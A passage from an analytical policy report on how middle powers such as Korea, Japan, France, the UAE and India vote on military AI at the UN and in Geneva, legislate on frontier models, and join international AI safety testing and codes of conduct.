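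The February vote is better evidence about alliance pressure, because the United States had made its opposition clear and almost no ally followed it. Korea had signed a technology agreement with Washington less than four months earlier but publicly welcomed a panel that Washington called an overreach. American allies can therefore disagree with the United States on AI in public, at least when many other countries do too and the panel cannot restrict any American company. A vote on compulsory inspections of American laboratories would be a much harder test of their willingness to disagree.

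Ambition explains little of this pattern. Japan wants to be the easiest country in the world in which to develop AI, and Norway is much better known for peace mediation than for AI ambitions, but both sponsored the 2024 texts and opposed the Russian draft. France shared its November position with the whole EU, including members with far smaller AI industries. If it turns out that Korea abstained while Japan voted no, Korea's wish to rank third in AI might explain the difference, but its ties with Russia or China might explain it equally well.

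Spain and Costa Rica came closer to acting as brokers than any of the five ambitious states. They led negotiations on a text that neither the United States nor China blocked. The agreement was weak on safety, but it created a panel that reports on AI's risks every year, and Spain later offered to host the panel's first meeting in person. El Salvador and Estonia then became co-chairs of the first Dialogue. Such posts aren't necessarily a reward for ambition, because the Assembly's president appoints the co-chairs and must choose one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

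The second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, should produce better evidence. Its co-chairs must consult governments and try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas", which will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy. Korea, Japan, France, the UAE and India could use those consultations to propose shared danger thresholds for frontier models, a task governments left unfinished after Seoul.

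## Votes and declarations on military AI

Korea, Japan, France, the UAE and India are all buying or developing weapons that use AI, and a strict rule on military AI could take some of those weapons away from their forces. None of the UN texts on civilian AI would limit anything these governments already own. Türkiye and Israel, which export armed drones, are useful comparisons, as is Brazil, which wants binding limits on autonomous weapons (those that can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one).

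Governments have discussed military AI in the General Assembly, at a series of special conferences and in arms-control talks in Geneva. Of these, only the Geneva talks might lead to a treaty.

### The votes in New York

Disarmament texts go first to the Assembly's First Committee and then to the plenary, so states usually vote on each one twice. Austria leads an annual resolution on autonomous weapons. The Netherlands and Korea lead a broader one on AI in the military domain. In 2025 Mexico and others added a resolution on AI in nuclear command, meaning the systems that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders. The table gives votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The 2025 figures come from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

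| Subject | Year | First Committee | Plenary | States against in the latest full count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons | 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Autonomous weapons | 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Autonomous weapons | 2026 | 163 in favour | – | – |
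| Military domain | 2024 | 165–2–6 | – | North Korea, Russia |
| Military domain | 2025 | 163–5–5 | 167–5–5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Nuclear command | 2025 | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain, United States |

The 2026 figure is from *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

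Official roll calls record each state's vote on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024. For 2025, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the states that opposed each text, and those that abstained on the first two. For those two texts, a state on neither list either voted in favour or did not vote. Since 177 of the 193 members voted on each, most of the unlisted states must have voted in favour.

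| State | Autonomous weapons, 2023 | Autonomous weapons, 2024 | Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Military domain, 2025 | Nuclear command, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korea | For | For | For or absent | Co-led the text | Not against |
| Japan | For | For | For or absent | For or absent | Abstained |
| France | For | For | For or absent | For or absent | Against |
| India | Against | Abstained | For or absent | For or absent | Abstained |
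| UAE | Abstained | For | For or absent | For or absent | Not against |
| Türkiye | Abstained | Abstained | Abstained | For or absent | Not against |
| Israel | Abstained | Abstained | Against | Against | Against |
| Brazil | For | For | Sponsor | For or absent | Not against |

Of these eight states, only India explained its vote on all three texts in 2025. Israel explained its vote on autonomous weapons, and France and Japan explained theirs on nuclear command.

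### India's change of vote

The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) records that India voted against the 2023 text. India abstained a year later. Its Permanent Mission to the UN argued in *India's Explanation of Vote* (2024) that the Geneva talks were the right forum because they aimed to balance "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives", and that a parallel process would duplicate their work. India also voted against two passages in the preamble, one on human rights law and criminal law and one that used concepts states had not agreed on. Russia had made a similar complaint about the forum in 2023.

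This argument explains only part of India's record. According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), the 2024 text set up talks in New York that were open to every state, which is the kind of parallel process India opposed. By its own reasoning, India should have opposed the 2024 text more strongly than the 2023 one. It may have disliked being in a minority of four with Russia, Belarus and Mali, but that is a guess.

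India's position in 2025 fits its argument better. The sponsors urged the Geneva group to finish its work instead of asking for another round of talks in New York. India neither opposed this text nor abstained. The sponsors had moved at least as far towards India's position as India had towards theirs.

India has a practical reason to prefer Geneva, where states decide by consensus and any one of them can block a text. In the General Assembly in New York, India has only one vote in 193. In 1996, Indian diplomats learned how much this difference matters when the Assembly adopted the nuclear test ban treaty that India had vetoed in Geneva.

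### When Washington changed its vote

The United States supported the resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 and the one on AI in the military domain in 2024. In 2025 it voted against the new resolutions on both topics. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over AI. The General Assembly had proposed nothing close to that, and the main new element in the text on the military domain was three days of informal discussion in Geneva.

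Few allies followed. Israel went from abstaining on autonomous weapons to voting against, and Argentina went from voting in favour to abstaining. Korea, Japan, France, Britain and Canada neither voted against nor abstained.

Several of the states most dependent on American protection moved in the opposite direction from the United States. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine voted for the 2023 text. All six abstained in 2024, when the United States was still in favour, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). In 2025, when the United States was against, only Poland among the six abstained again. Alliance pressure can't explain this pattern. The six may have objected to the New York talks in the 2024 text, which the sponsors left out in 2025.

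Support was less solid than the vote totals suggest. In the 2025 plenary, seven states abstained on the autonomous weapons text as a whole, but as many as 15 abstained on individual paragraphs. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called the text "a modest approach" and criticized it for not launching negotiations. American allies faced few consequences for supporting it.

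The vote on nuclear command divided states differently. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. France, Britain and the United States opposed the resolution and gave a joint explanation. All three had promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so they probably objected to the Assembly setting rules for their arsenals rather than to the principle. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed the resolution or abstained. India did not oppose it, so it must have abstained. Japan, which has no nuclear weapons but relies on American ones for its defence, also abstained, as NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reports.

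Among the five ambitious states, France's vote is the clearest case of a state rejecting a text that concerned weapons it already had. Ambition in AI is a poor explanation, because Britain, Russia and North Korea, which also have nuclear weapons, voted the same way despite their very different positions in AI.

### The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña

The Netherlands held the first conference on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, in The Hague in February 2023. Governments issued a Call to Action, which invited states to draw up national strategies and continue their discussions. More than 50 countries endorsed it, including the United States and China.

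The United States used the same conference to launch its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that join promise to review weapons for compliance with international law, test them thoroughly, train their users and make sure they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is voluntary, and more than 50 states had joined by the end of 2024, including Korea, Japan, France, Türkiye and Israel, but not India, Brazil or China. Israel and Türkiye thus accepted guidelines that they would apply to themselves, though neither ever voted for Austria's resolution.

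Korea hosted the second REAIM conference in Seoul in September 2024. Its Blueprint for Action was more specific than the text from The Hague. Governments agreed that humans should stay involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that AI must not help anyone spread weapons of mass destruction. More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, including several that had not endorsed the Hague text. China, the only rival of the United States to endorse the Hague text, did not endorse the Blueprint.

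The third conference, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, drew less support. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed its declaration on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. RSIS (2026) counted 40 signatories later that month, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since listed 45. The declaration was the first REAIM text that neither the United States nor China endorsed.

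The signatories agreed to 20 principles, none of which would require an army to give up a weapon. They accepted human responsibility for weapons that use AI, and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. They would share information about national oversight "where consistent with national security", which lets each government decide how much to reveal. REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026) covers the benefits of military AI, such as keeping soldiers out of danger and protecting civilians, before the risks.

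Korea, Japan, France and Türkiye endorsed the text even though the United States did not. India, the UAE, Israel and Brazil are missing from the Spanish list of endorsers, and no single reason explains their absence. Israel opposes most limits on military AI. Brazil wants stricter limits and might see a voluntary text as a distraction from a treaty, although Austria, Ireland and Panama also want a treaty and still endorsed the text.

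RSIS says it is unclear whether there will be a fourth conference, and suggests that a new one would have to do more than produce another document for governments to endorse.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Government experts have met in their current format since 2017. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, notes that they agree on some core principles, namely that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. They disagree about whether new rules are needed and, if so, whether the rules should bind states.

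From 2024 the Dutch chair of the expert group on autonomous weapons, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), developed a "rolling text", a draft of possible rules that was revised after each session. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the draft good enough to start negotiating. A year later 76 states had taken that position, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By the same count, 130 states had at some point supported a binding instrument.

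In September 2026 the experts agreed on a text to send to the convention's review conference in November. The head of Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards binding rules with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reports in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

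Around 100 countries supported binding rules on autonomous weapons, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). The conference ended on 21 November with a weaker result. Governments agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not agree to make it binding (ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

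The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons operate by consensus, so a few countries could block a proposal that would easily win a majority vote at the UN General Assembly in New York. Campaigners could pursue a treaty in another forum, as Canada did with landmines, but it would not restrain the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons.

### Do exports and threats explain resistance better than status?

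Human Rights Watch (2024) linked votes against the 2023 text, and abstentions on it, to investment in autonomous weapons, and named China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye as heavy investors. The group campaigns for a treaty, but the link is plausible, particularly for Türkiye and Israel. Both sell drones, and a ban could stop them from selling the next generation of their products.

However, other arms exporters voted in favour. France is one of the largest in the world, Korea has become a major one, and the United States, the largest of all, supported the text twice. An exporter has little reason to fear a resolution that only calls for more discussion, so its position in Geneva, where the result might bind it, is a better test. BriefTea's *Russia blocks UN treaty on autonomous weapons, defying 100+ nations*, a one-paragraph summary of a Guardian report, says that Britain, France and Germany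 also resisted being bound. If that is right, France resisted binding rules in Geneva after supporting resolutions in New York that committed it to nothing. The summary is weak evidence for such a serious charge, though, and it doesn't give France's reasons.

The evidence that military threats matter is stronger. Poland and the Baltic states abstained in 2024, and the next year they announced that they were leaving the landmine treaty because of Russia. All four are also missing from the A Coruña list. They have no serious claim to a high rank in AI, and as small or medium-sized democracies they might have hoped to gain credit by supporting limits. India's explanation of its 2024 votes also suggests that threats matter, since it defended anti-personnel mines as a legitimate need of states "with long borders".

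A threat does not determine how a state votes, however. Finland has a long border with Russia and left the landmine treaty too, yet it voted for the autonomous weapons text in 2024 and endorsed the principles from A Coruña. Japan and South Korea are both close to North Korea's missiles, and both voted in favour in 2023 and 2024.

Ambition in AI explains the votes even less well. Saudi Arabia and the UAE are neighbours with similar hopes of becoming AI powers, but Saudi Arabia abstained in all three plenary votes on autonomous weapons, while the UAE abstained in 2023 and voted in favour in 2024. Brazil and India both want to be a leading voice for developing countries, but Brazil sponsored the 2025 text and India had opposed or abstained on the two before it. The desire for status may still make a government want to host a conference or lead a resolution, but it is a poor guide to which weapons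 that government would give up.

### Korea as a convener

Korea has done more than any of the other four ambitious states to sustain discussion of military AI. It hosted the Seoul conference and, with the Netherlands, brought the subject to the General Assembly. According to a United Nations transcript, 63 states had joined as sponsors when the two countries introduced the 2025 text. Korea went ahead in the weeks around its technology agreement with the United States, which voted against the text. This is a small but real sign of independence that alliance pressure can't explain. These roles also bring Korea no obvious income or protection, so a desire for status is a reasonable explanation.

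Korea has put its diplomatic effort into texts that do not restrict its own forces, though this does not prove that it opposes a binding ban. It did not sponsor Austria's resolution in 2025 or join the seven states that proposed negotiations in Geneva. It was one of the three most frequent speakers at the experts' final session, but the other two were Russia and the United States, so speaking often is not a sign of wanting strict rules.

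Korea has stayed out of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions because it expects to need such weapons against North Korea, and it may want to keep autonomous weapons available for the same reason. It also has fewer young men to conscript each year, which makes machines that can guard a border with little supervision more attractive. A voluntary text lets Korea earn credit as a host without giving up the option of using them, whereas a ban might force it to choose between the two. The Geneva mandate runs until 2028, and before then Korea will have to decide whether to support a binding text, oppose it, or let Russia and the United States block it.

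## Binding rules at home and by treaty

Ministers from Korea, Japan, France, the UAE and India endorsed the Seoul text on severe risks in May 2024. Each country could then have written a law for developers without waiting for a treaty, but by late 2026 only Korea had written its own. France's binding rules come from the EU, and in 2023 the French government tried to keep the most important of them out of the law.

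### How much of the rulebook is law

In June and July 2026, Schwab and colleagues reviewed the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty AI middle powers, counting the EU as one. They looked for provisions on assessing large-scale risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They coded each document's legal form separately from the force of its wording, because a voluntary guideline can still use the word "must". If a full search found nothing on a subject, they recorded that as a result too.

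Of the 382 provisions found in 101 documents, only 85 (22 per cent) were in binding law. The EU had 26 of these and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions had none. Binding provisions often do not apply to the companies that build models. All twelve of Britain's binding provisions are in laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on a model's developer.

Rules on testing have the least legal force. Of 136 provisions, six are binding, and only two of those apply to a model's developer, one in the EU's AI Act and the other in Article 30 of Korea's AI law. The study's abstract contradicts this count by stating that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a developer. Article 30 may also be a weak example, because Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* places the safety measures for the most powerful systems in Article 32. Either way, no developer in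 the twenty jurisdictions clearly has to let outsiders test a model before release, since even the EU accepts a company's own tests.

Schwab and colleagues examined what documents require and did not check whether anyone complies. They usually counted one provision per section, so a long, weak document can outscore a short, strict one. They drew their four subjects partly from EU law, which helps the EU's score, and they left out defence and national security. Nobody on the team read Korean or Arabic well, so they relied on AI-assisted translation and outside experts for those documents.

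### Korea's threshold

Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It mostly deals with AI in sensitive fields such as medicine, energy and transport, and with labels for AI-generated content. Separate duties apply to the most capable systems. According to 윤 (2026), in *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니*, a system falls under them only if its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and it poses a grave risk to people's basic rights. The company then has to identify, assess and reduce the risks and keep monitoring the system. Under a draft notice described in Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, it would also have to submit the results.

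Schwab and colleagues write that, of the jurisdictions in their sample, only Korea and the EU have legislated binding duties for developers of general-purpose models. But they note that the Korean law doesn't name biological weapons or loss of control among the risks.

They also used the threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which countries host a frontier developer. By their estimates, no Korean company had trained a model that large by the end of July 2026, so the duties applied only to foreign developers. Korea intends to reach them, and its law covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market. OpenAI and Google are among the companies that need a representative in the country, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*.

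Korean companies could soon cross the threshold, though. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, a reasonable figure for an Nvidia H100, 26,000 chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 111 days. Korea's October 2025 announcement covered ten times that many Nvidia chips.

South Korea's fines are small. Digital Watch's *South Korea sets the global standard for frontier AI regulation* puts the maximum at 30 million won, about $20,000, and says that officials will prefer to order corrections first. An order to suspend a service would hurt a large company far more than the fine.

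For now, companies are unlikely to face even the fine. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported that in December 2025 the science ministry refused to suspend the duties but promised to suspend fines. The grace period lasts at least a year. According to the International Trade Administration, an American government agency, the ministry will also generally put off investigations, except after serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry said companies needed time and advice to comply, which is plausible for a new law with many vague terms.

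Since then Korean politicians have proposed both tightening and loosening the Act. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills to amend it between 22 June and 3 August 2026. One would let the state designate and manage high-risk models, which at present would mainly affect American companies. Another would exempt simple image editing from the labelling rule, which would help Korean companies immediately. A third would add security duties for AI agents, which Korean companies also sell.

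In November, the government's AI strategy committee decided to amend existing laws before writing new ones and to clarify companies' duties rather than add to them, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. It made an exception for misuse that threatens lives or basic rights and that current law can't handle. It also plans separate legislation for defence, which the Act leaves out.

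### France, Mistral and the EU AI Act

In autumn 2023, EU negotiators were close to agreeing on the AI Act. Spain, which was chairing the talks among governments, had proposed stricter rules for the most powerful foundation models. At a working meeting on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy unexpectedly opposed any such rules. According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, the European Parliament's representatives reportedly ended the meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss.

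Nine days later the three governments circulated a joint paper. They wanted the law to regulate risky applications and leave the underlying models to "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted in Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). Critics pointed out that nobody outside the companies would check whether they followed such a code. The governments' case for regulating applications was much like the one Naver later made for judging services rather than models. Its weakness is that a company that builds a product on someone else's model can't easily find out what dangerous abilities the model has.

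Mistral was only a few months old. According to *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (Meyer, 2023), its lobbying was led by Cédric O, a co-founder who had been Emmanuel Macron's digital minister until 2022. Germany had its own favourite, Aleph Alpha, and both companies opposed regulating foundation models. This is the best evidence in any of the five countries that a government resisted a safety rule to protect a national champion, but it isn't conclusive. European industry as a whole was lobbying for the same thing, and Italy joined France and Germany without having a company comparable to Mistral.

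The three governments lost on the main point. Under the final Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer has to test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The Office can demand information, run its own evaluations and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Chatham House nonetheless credits France and Germany with weakening the Act's requirements for foundation models. That is fair if the Act is compared with Parliament's position, which was strict rules for all foundation models.

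The European threshold is a tenth of the Korean one, and Mistral's largest models are probably above it. So France, unlike Korea, probably has a domestic developer subject to binding safety duties.

A code of practice sets out how developers can meet those duties. Its safety chapter covers loss of control and weapons of mass destruction. Mistral signed the code in July 2025. That month, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to postpone parts of the Act by two years, including the duties on general-purpose models. These positions are compatible, because a company that would rather not have a law may still want a clear way to comply with it.

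Signing the code was also a limited commitment for Mistral, because the code, unlike the Act itself, is not binding. Schwab and colleagues point out that following the code doesn't legally guarantee that a company has complied with the Act. The EU has since amended the Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which removed the European Commission's power to extend the code to companies that had not signed. Mistral's failure to publish a full safety framework doesn't prove a breach of the code, because signatories send their frameworks to the AI Office and need not publish them in full.

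In November 2025, France and Germany called for a one-year delay to the Act's rules on high-risk uses such as hiring and lending. This is weaker evidence of favouritism than the 2023 paper, because those rules apply to thousands of companies and the duties on Mistral's models were separate.

### Guidance in Japan, India and the UAE

Japan's 2025 AI law is mainly meant to promote research and use. Under it, companies are asked to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful cases and give advice, but the law contains no fines. Schwab and colleagues found 25 relevant provisions in Japan, none of them in binding law.

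According to one Japanese expert, companies in Japan take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". Companies that want to sell generative AI to the government also have to pass checks before release and again after a major update. Japan may therefore get more compliance than its laws suggest, at least from companies that depend on its ministries for business. An American developer with few Japanese government contracts has less reason to comply. Japan's AI ambitions are unlikely to explain this approach, since its ministries steered other industries through guidance long before it had those ambitions.

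India has twenty provisions in nine documents, only one of which is binding. It applies to online platforms, which must report certain criminal material and can lose their legal protection for what users post. India's 2025 AI governance guidelines recommend that a person approve any critical action an AI system takes on its own. They also propose a national database of AI incidents that would carry no penalties, so companies have less reason to hide what went wrong. The database is a sensible way to learn about accidents, but it wouldn't require anyone to prevent them.

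The UAE has 32 provisions, more than Japan or India, but only two are binding. Both are in the data-protection rules of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own regulations. Emirati documents contain nearly three-quarters of the survey's prohibitions on loss of control. One of these prohibitions is that AI should not autonomously hurt or deceive people, but it belongs to a set of non-binding ethical principles.

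The UAE central bank's guidance on AI is formally voluntary, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. The UAE could use similar leverage over G42, which depends on the state, or write safety conditions into the permits for OpenAI's data centre in Abu Dhabi. No binding rule in the survey requires either company to test a model there, and the UAE has no duty to report serious AI incidents.

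### The Council of Europe convention

The only binding international treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety* lists the negotiators as the Council's 46 member states, the EU, Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay.

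Two years later the treaty had 21 signatures and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that Japan and Canada signed on 11 February 2025, during the Paris summit. Britain and the United States had signed on the first day. France has not signed separately, but the EU's ratification covers it.

The treaty is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including three from the Council's member states, according to Wahl in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU has ratified it but is not a member state, so four more parties must ratify, including three members. The Council of Europe says the treaty will open to the rest of the world only after that, so the absence of Korea, India and the UAE is not evidence that they object to it.

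The convention requires very little on severe risks. Its parties must assess and manage the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider whether to ban some uses. Schwab and colleagues found nothing in it about loss of control or weapons of mass destruction, and it makes an exception for national security. Governments may choose how to deal with private companies. Norway and the EU have declared that they will apply the convention's obligations to companies directly, while Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU plans to meet its obligations through the AI Act, so its ratification probably changes little for European developers. Japan has not yet chosen its approach to companies, and could probably ratify without regulating frontier models more strictly than it does now.

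### Do governments stop at their own champions?

If ambition makes governments protective, they should accept safety rules that bind only foreign developers and resist those that bind a national champion.

| State | Binding safety duty on developers of the most capable models | Does it reach a domestic developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Korea | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations | Not by July 2026 |
| France | Yes, through the EU, above 10²⁵ operations | Probably, Mistral |
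| Japan | No | – |
| India | No | – |
| UAE | No | – |

France in 2023 fits the prediction well. Korea fits it so far, but the main test will come when a Korean company trains a model above the threshold. The government could then enforce the law, raise the threshold, or decide that the model fails one of the other two conditions. The last option would be the hardest for outsiders to challenge, because "state-of-the-art" and "grave risk" are matters of judgement. Lee Jae Myung's promise to put Korea in the top three probably does not explain the suspension of fines, because the previous government, under which the law passed, had announced much the same goal.

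Japan, India and the UAE have not adopted Korea's threshold, even though each could use it to bind OpenAI and Google without affecting any domestic company. This doesn't fit the earlier calculation of when a state signs, because such a rule would put almost no burden on the state's own developers. These governments may worry more about access to foreign models than about their own companies. Chatham House argues that this worry has made middle powers less willing to regulate strictly, and it must have grown after the cut-off of June 2026. American pressure may also explain Japan's choice, since Japan has promised Washington a "pro-innovation" policy, but Korea made the same promise and kept its law.

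A simpler explanation for the lack of rules is that these countries have little to regulate. Schwab and colleagues stress that a state without a frontier developer cannot regulate a model at the stage when its abilities are set. It can regulate the banks, hospitals and platforms that use the model, and most of the twenty jurisdictions have put their rules there. They have 90 prohibitions on uses of AI and only 24 on what a system is able to do. Countries without AI ambitions end up with much the same result as ambitious ones. South Africa and Switzerland have no target like Korea's, and neither has a binding rule on general-purpose models.

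Some countries with small AI industries want strict rules. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted bills that would require developers to assess risks, and Brazil's would also require them to report serious incidents. This is consistent with the idea that governments regulate more freely when they have no major AI company of their own to protect. But none of the four bills has passed, and Brazil's has been before its legislature for more than three years, so it is too early to say whether these governments will accept the drawbacks of strict rules.

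The "little to regulate" explanation doesn't fit France, which fought the model rules because it had something for them to regulate. It is also too broad as an excuse for other countries, because a country can make demands of a model built elsewhere. Korea and the EU both apply their laws to foreign developers that want their customers. How much a country can demand depends on the size of its market. A developer would be reluctant to leave the EU or India, but it might leave a much smaller country rather than retest a model for it.

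## Attempts to mediate and to build coalitions

A country whose market is too small to force rules on foreign developers can still try to persuade countries with larger markets. Britain did this in 2023 when it invited China to the Bletchley summit. According to the British Foreign Policy Group's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the government insisted on the invitation despite reported resistance from other countries and unease among British MPs. The United States and China then both signed the summit's declaration on catastrophic harm.

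Britain has come as close as any middle power to brokerage in the strict sense, because it overcame its allies' reluctance to include China in the 2023 Bletchley Park summit and accepted a quarrel over the invitation. China seems to have needed less persuading, but it did not sign the ministerial statement in Seoul six months later. It is also doubtful whether Britain counts as a middle power. Google DeepMind's base in London gave it a standing with the American and Chinese governments that Korea or the UAE would struggle to match.

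### Japan's code of conduct

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023 and launched the Hiroshima AI Process at the leaders' summit in May. By 30 October the members had agreed on principles and a voluntary code for developers of advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions, such as testing for risks before and after release, publishing a system's limits and protecting model weights from theft. The G7 published it two days before the Bletchley summit, and the British Foreign Policy Group notes that some commentators took this as a snub to Britain's own plans. Japan and Britain, both middle powers, were competing for much the same role, which looks like rivalry for status, although the timing may have been a coincidence.

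In May 2024 Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, launched a Friends Group for governments that supported the Hiroshima AI Process. Joining required very little, and the group began with 49 countries and regions, including Korea, India, the UAE and Singapore but not China.

Companies had more to do under the process. In April 2025 the OECD published the first answers under its reporting framework, from 20 organisations. NTT, NEC and Fujitsu took part alongside OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, so Japan drew in its own companies, none of which had signed the Seoul commitments. Participation appears to have grown slowly since then. According to Digital Watch, the OECD's secretary-general, Mathias Cormann, mentioned 25 organisations when he discussed transparency in New Delhi in February 2026. Nobody checks the answers, and a company that describes weak safeguards faces no penalty.

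Japan's influence on other governments is harder to judge. In 2023 the EU was writing a binding law while the United States preferred voluntary promises, so a text that both accepted had some value. A chair usually has a large influence on such a text, but the negotiators' drafts are not public. The code also matched Japan's preference for guidance over law, so Japan gave up little to get it.

The G7's leaders have since paid less attention to the process. In June 2024 they planned to create a brand to support the code, according to the Council of the EU's *International summits addressing artificial intelligence*. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes an update to the reporting scheme in May 2026, but the leaders did not mention it in the texts from their Évian summit the next month. If Japan wanted prestige from the process, this must be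 disappointing. But a dull scheme that officials and companies keep running through several changes of chair may do more for safety than a paragraph in a communiqué.

### Testing models together

The network of AI safety institutes began with a Statement of Intent in Seoul and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. The ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Korea, Singapore and the United States, which became the chair. India was not a founding member and announced its own institute only in January 2025.

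Singapore did an unusually large share of the work. It ran a first trial with the United States and Britain, then led a larger multilingual test with Japan. Testers from several members, including France and Korea, gave more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models, one from Mistral and one from Google. They worked in ten languages, including Cantonese, Korean and Kiswahili. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker outside English, and human graders sometimes disagreed with the AI system that marked the answers. In July 2025 the network tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private data, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks.

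These exercises would matter for any agreement that sets a threshold. If institutes in Tokyo and Paris test the same model and get different results, they can't say whether it has crossed that threshold. However, the testers used models that were already public, so no company's release depended on the results.

The members bore small costs. In San Francisco, Korea pledged $1.8 million a year for four years to study the risks of AI-generated content. Its proposed AI budget for 2026 was nearly four thousand times the annual pledge.

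In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. They dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had done earlier that year. The other members may have given it up to keep the Trump administration involved. That would be a modest form of mediation, since the joint testing could continue under any name. Who proposed the change is not publicly known.

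British officials have also helped other governments directly. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, count similar institutes in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and write that Britain often assisted. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists a separate agreement on AI safety that Singapore and Britain signed in November 2024.

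But Britain's institute relies on developers' goodwill, because it can't compel them to share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that its early access to new models has been under threat. It also can't pass that access on. In April 2026 it could use Mythos when most other governments could not, so membership of the network evidently did not bring access to the models that worried its members most.

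### Evidence that both superpowers could use

At Bletchley, participating countries also agreed to work towards a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks, according to the UK government's statement as chair. This led to the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain provided the secretariat, and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, led the writing. Thirty countries, including China and the United States, nominated experts to the advisory panel for the first full edition in January 2025. The United States did not back the second edition in February 2026.

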